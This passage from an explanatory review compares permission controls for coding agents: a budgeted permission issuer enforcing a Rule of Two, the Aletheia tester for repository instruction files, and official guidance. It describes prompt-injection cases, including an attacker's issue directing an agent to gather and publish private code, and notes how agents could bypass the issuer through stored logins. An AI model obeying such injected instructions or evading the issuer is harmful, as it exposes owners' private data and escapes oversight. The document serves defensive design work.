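The ceiling can enforce Meta's Rule of Two. To do this, the issuer keeps a record of the kinds of access the agent has had during the session, including under rights that have ended, because a private file the agent read earlier may still be in the model's context.

While the agent holds borrowed rights, its budget falls each minute by

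ρ = s · Σ h·w,

less whatever is refilled. The sum runs over the borrowed rights. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, it is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

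In the paper's example, an agent with a budget of 600 units repairs a build in a public repository. The session already has one property, because the agent can read issues written by strangers. Reading the code therefore costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds another property, since anyone can see what the agent publishes, and raises the cost of both rights together to 12 units a minute, or about 14 after the increase for a repeated request. The agent reads for six minutes, then holds both rights for another six:

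6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

Taking both rights for 20 minutes at the start would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units. An agent that tries to use fewer units would therefore hold write access for 6 minutes instead of 20.

In the second scenario, an attacker's issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories, one at a time, before its allowance no longer covers a ninth. The ceiling blocks the pull request that would have published the code. The owner receives one request covering 22 private repositories when the agent should only be summarising issues, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts.

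These figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the mechanism. They have not measured whether real agents finish their tasks under such a budget or how well the budget withstands real attacks. They propose an experiment comparing four conditions: no information about costs, an instruction to prefer fewer rights, visible costs, and visible costs with an enforced budget. The experiment would measure both task completion and unnecessary access.

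Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of charging for risky access to a 2004 proposal for the US intelligence community. Designers of later schemes worried that constant decisions about budgets would burden people. A model can compare costs at every step without fatigue, but it has no built-in incentive to save its budget, and nobody yet knows whether it would use the costs well.

The issuer decides permissions using fixed rules, so the model's choices cannot loosen the limits. An injected instruction can still lead the agent to request more permissions, or to waste the budget and delay legitimate work. The rules also depend on accurate tool labels. If someone labels a tool as unable to send data out when it can, the issuer may allow a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose these labels, with a program checking them against the tool's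 declared permissions and, where available, its code.

The hardest condition to meet is that every action the agent can take must pass through the issuer. An agent in an ordinary developer's shell could ignore the issuer and use a stored cloud login, so the design would also need a sandbox.

A budget charged by the minute also does little against quick damage such as the deletion at PocketOS. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the ceiling forbid any right whose misuse would be irreversible, or that a person approve each use of it. Such a ceiling can also block legitimate work. For example, a session that has read both private code and issues filed by strangers cannot publish anything unless the owner grants an exception, even if the developer wants to move some of that code into a public project.

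Developers can already approximate one part of the design with GitHub App installation tokens, which expire after one hour. To end access sooner, they would need a way to revoke the token during the task, or a proxy that stops using it.

### Testing whether a requested permission is necessary

A repository's own instruction file can ask for more access than a task needs, and most models in the GitInject tests followed malicious instructions placed in such a file. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, present a program that examines these files before a developer relies on them. Given a coding task and tests for its result, Aletheia works as follows:

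1. A language model translates the instruction file into a list of permissions. An instruction to upload an archive, for example, becomes permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and contact a server.
2. An agent performs the task in a sandbox with all of these permissions, plus those that the task itself requires.
3. Aletheia restores the project and repeats the task once for each permission, with only that permission removed. The agent still sees the original instructions.
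4. The same tests check the result of every run.

Let Y be the result with all permissions and Y₋ₚ the result without permission p. Let A and A₋ₚ be the operations that the two sandboxes allow. Aletheia calls p unnecessary if

Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A₋ₚ ⊊ A.

In words, both results pass the tests, and removing p reduced the agent's access. The last condition matters because permissions overlap. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder. A file that requests n permissions needs n + 1 runs. One unnecessary permission is enough for Aletheia to flag the file as suspicious.

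Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 malicious instruction files and 85 harmless ones. The malicious files and five of the harmless ones came from AIShellJack, a benchmark for attacks on coding agents. The other 80 came from a collection of files from real projects. Aletheia flagged every malicious file and three harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. On average, testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22.

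The test included only 85 harmless files, so the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Even 3.5% would be a nuisance if attacks are rare. If one file in a thousand were malicious, Aletheia would raise about 35 false alarms for each real attack.

The test was also easier because every run asked the agent, which used GPT-5.5, to rename one Python function without changing its behaviour. Almost any upload or search for credentials is irrelevant to that task. A legitimate instruction to publish the documentation after each change is also irrelevant to it, and Shi and colleagues accept that files need testing against the tasks they are meant for.

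Aletheia can flag a file only if the agent completes the task both with and without some permission. The agent therefore completed the renaming task in both conditions for all 314 malicious files. Shi and colleagues do not report how often it did so for the harmless files. Failed runs could lower the error rate, because an unflagged harmless file counts as a correct answer even if the agent never finished the task.

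A language model lists the permissions, but functional tests and a comparison of the sandboxes determine which ones are unnecessary. A persuasive file could still mislead the model into omitting a permission. The file might then pass, and a developer could use it with an agent that has much broader access. Aletheia checks the list for omissions, but the evaluation does not report the accuracy of this step separately. The method would also miss an instruction to write insecure code, because following it requires only permission to edit the project.

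The results also cannot be combined into a minimal set of permissions. If a file requests two editing tools, the agent may still work with one of them missing, but not with both missing. Aletheia is therefore better suited to checking an instruction file when somebody changes it than to setting an agent's permissions for each new task.

### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It warns against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer appropriate. It also warns against fixed keys that several agents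 share. CISA (2026), the American agency that took part, also recommends continuous monitoring.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner. Roles should be built around small tasks, with separate roles for reading and for making changes, and extra rights should expire when the work that needed them ends. Microsoft also wants organisations to examine what an agent's permissions allow in combination, since several reasonable roles can together permit something harmful.

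The US standards institute, NIST, has not yet set requirements. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, outlines a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

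The table compares the main demands of the agencies and Microsoft with the three research designs.

| Demand | Fixed tiers | Elastic least privilege | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identity for each agent | Identifies the definition, not the running agent | Compatible, but not required | Not covered |
| Rights limited to the task | Limited to a type of agent | Yes | Detects excess but grants nothing |
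| Extra rights that expire | No | Yes | No |
| Checks during the work | Some commands and file changes, in some harnesses | Yes, if all access goes through the issuer | Only in the test sandbox |
| Control of risky combinations | No | Yes, through the ceiling | No |
| Records for an investigation | Installations and configuration changes | Grants and calls | Findings about the instruction file |

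Elastic least privilege meets the most requirements, but it is still a proposal. Rel(AI)Build is working software, but it checks an agent's tier at installation, which is close to what the agencies criticise. Its command checks reduce this problem where the harness supports them.

The guidance offers no evidence that these measures work. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios, and Microsoft gives no measurements. Many teams also want coding agents to deploy to production, which conflicts with the advice to give agents only low-risk tasks. A team that follows the advice could give the agent a disposable machine and a one-hour token for a single repository, and leave deployment to people.
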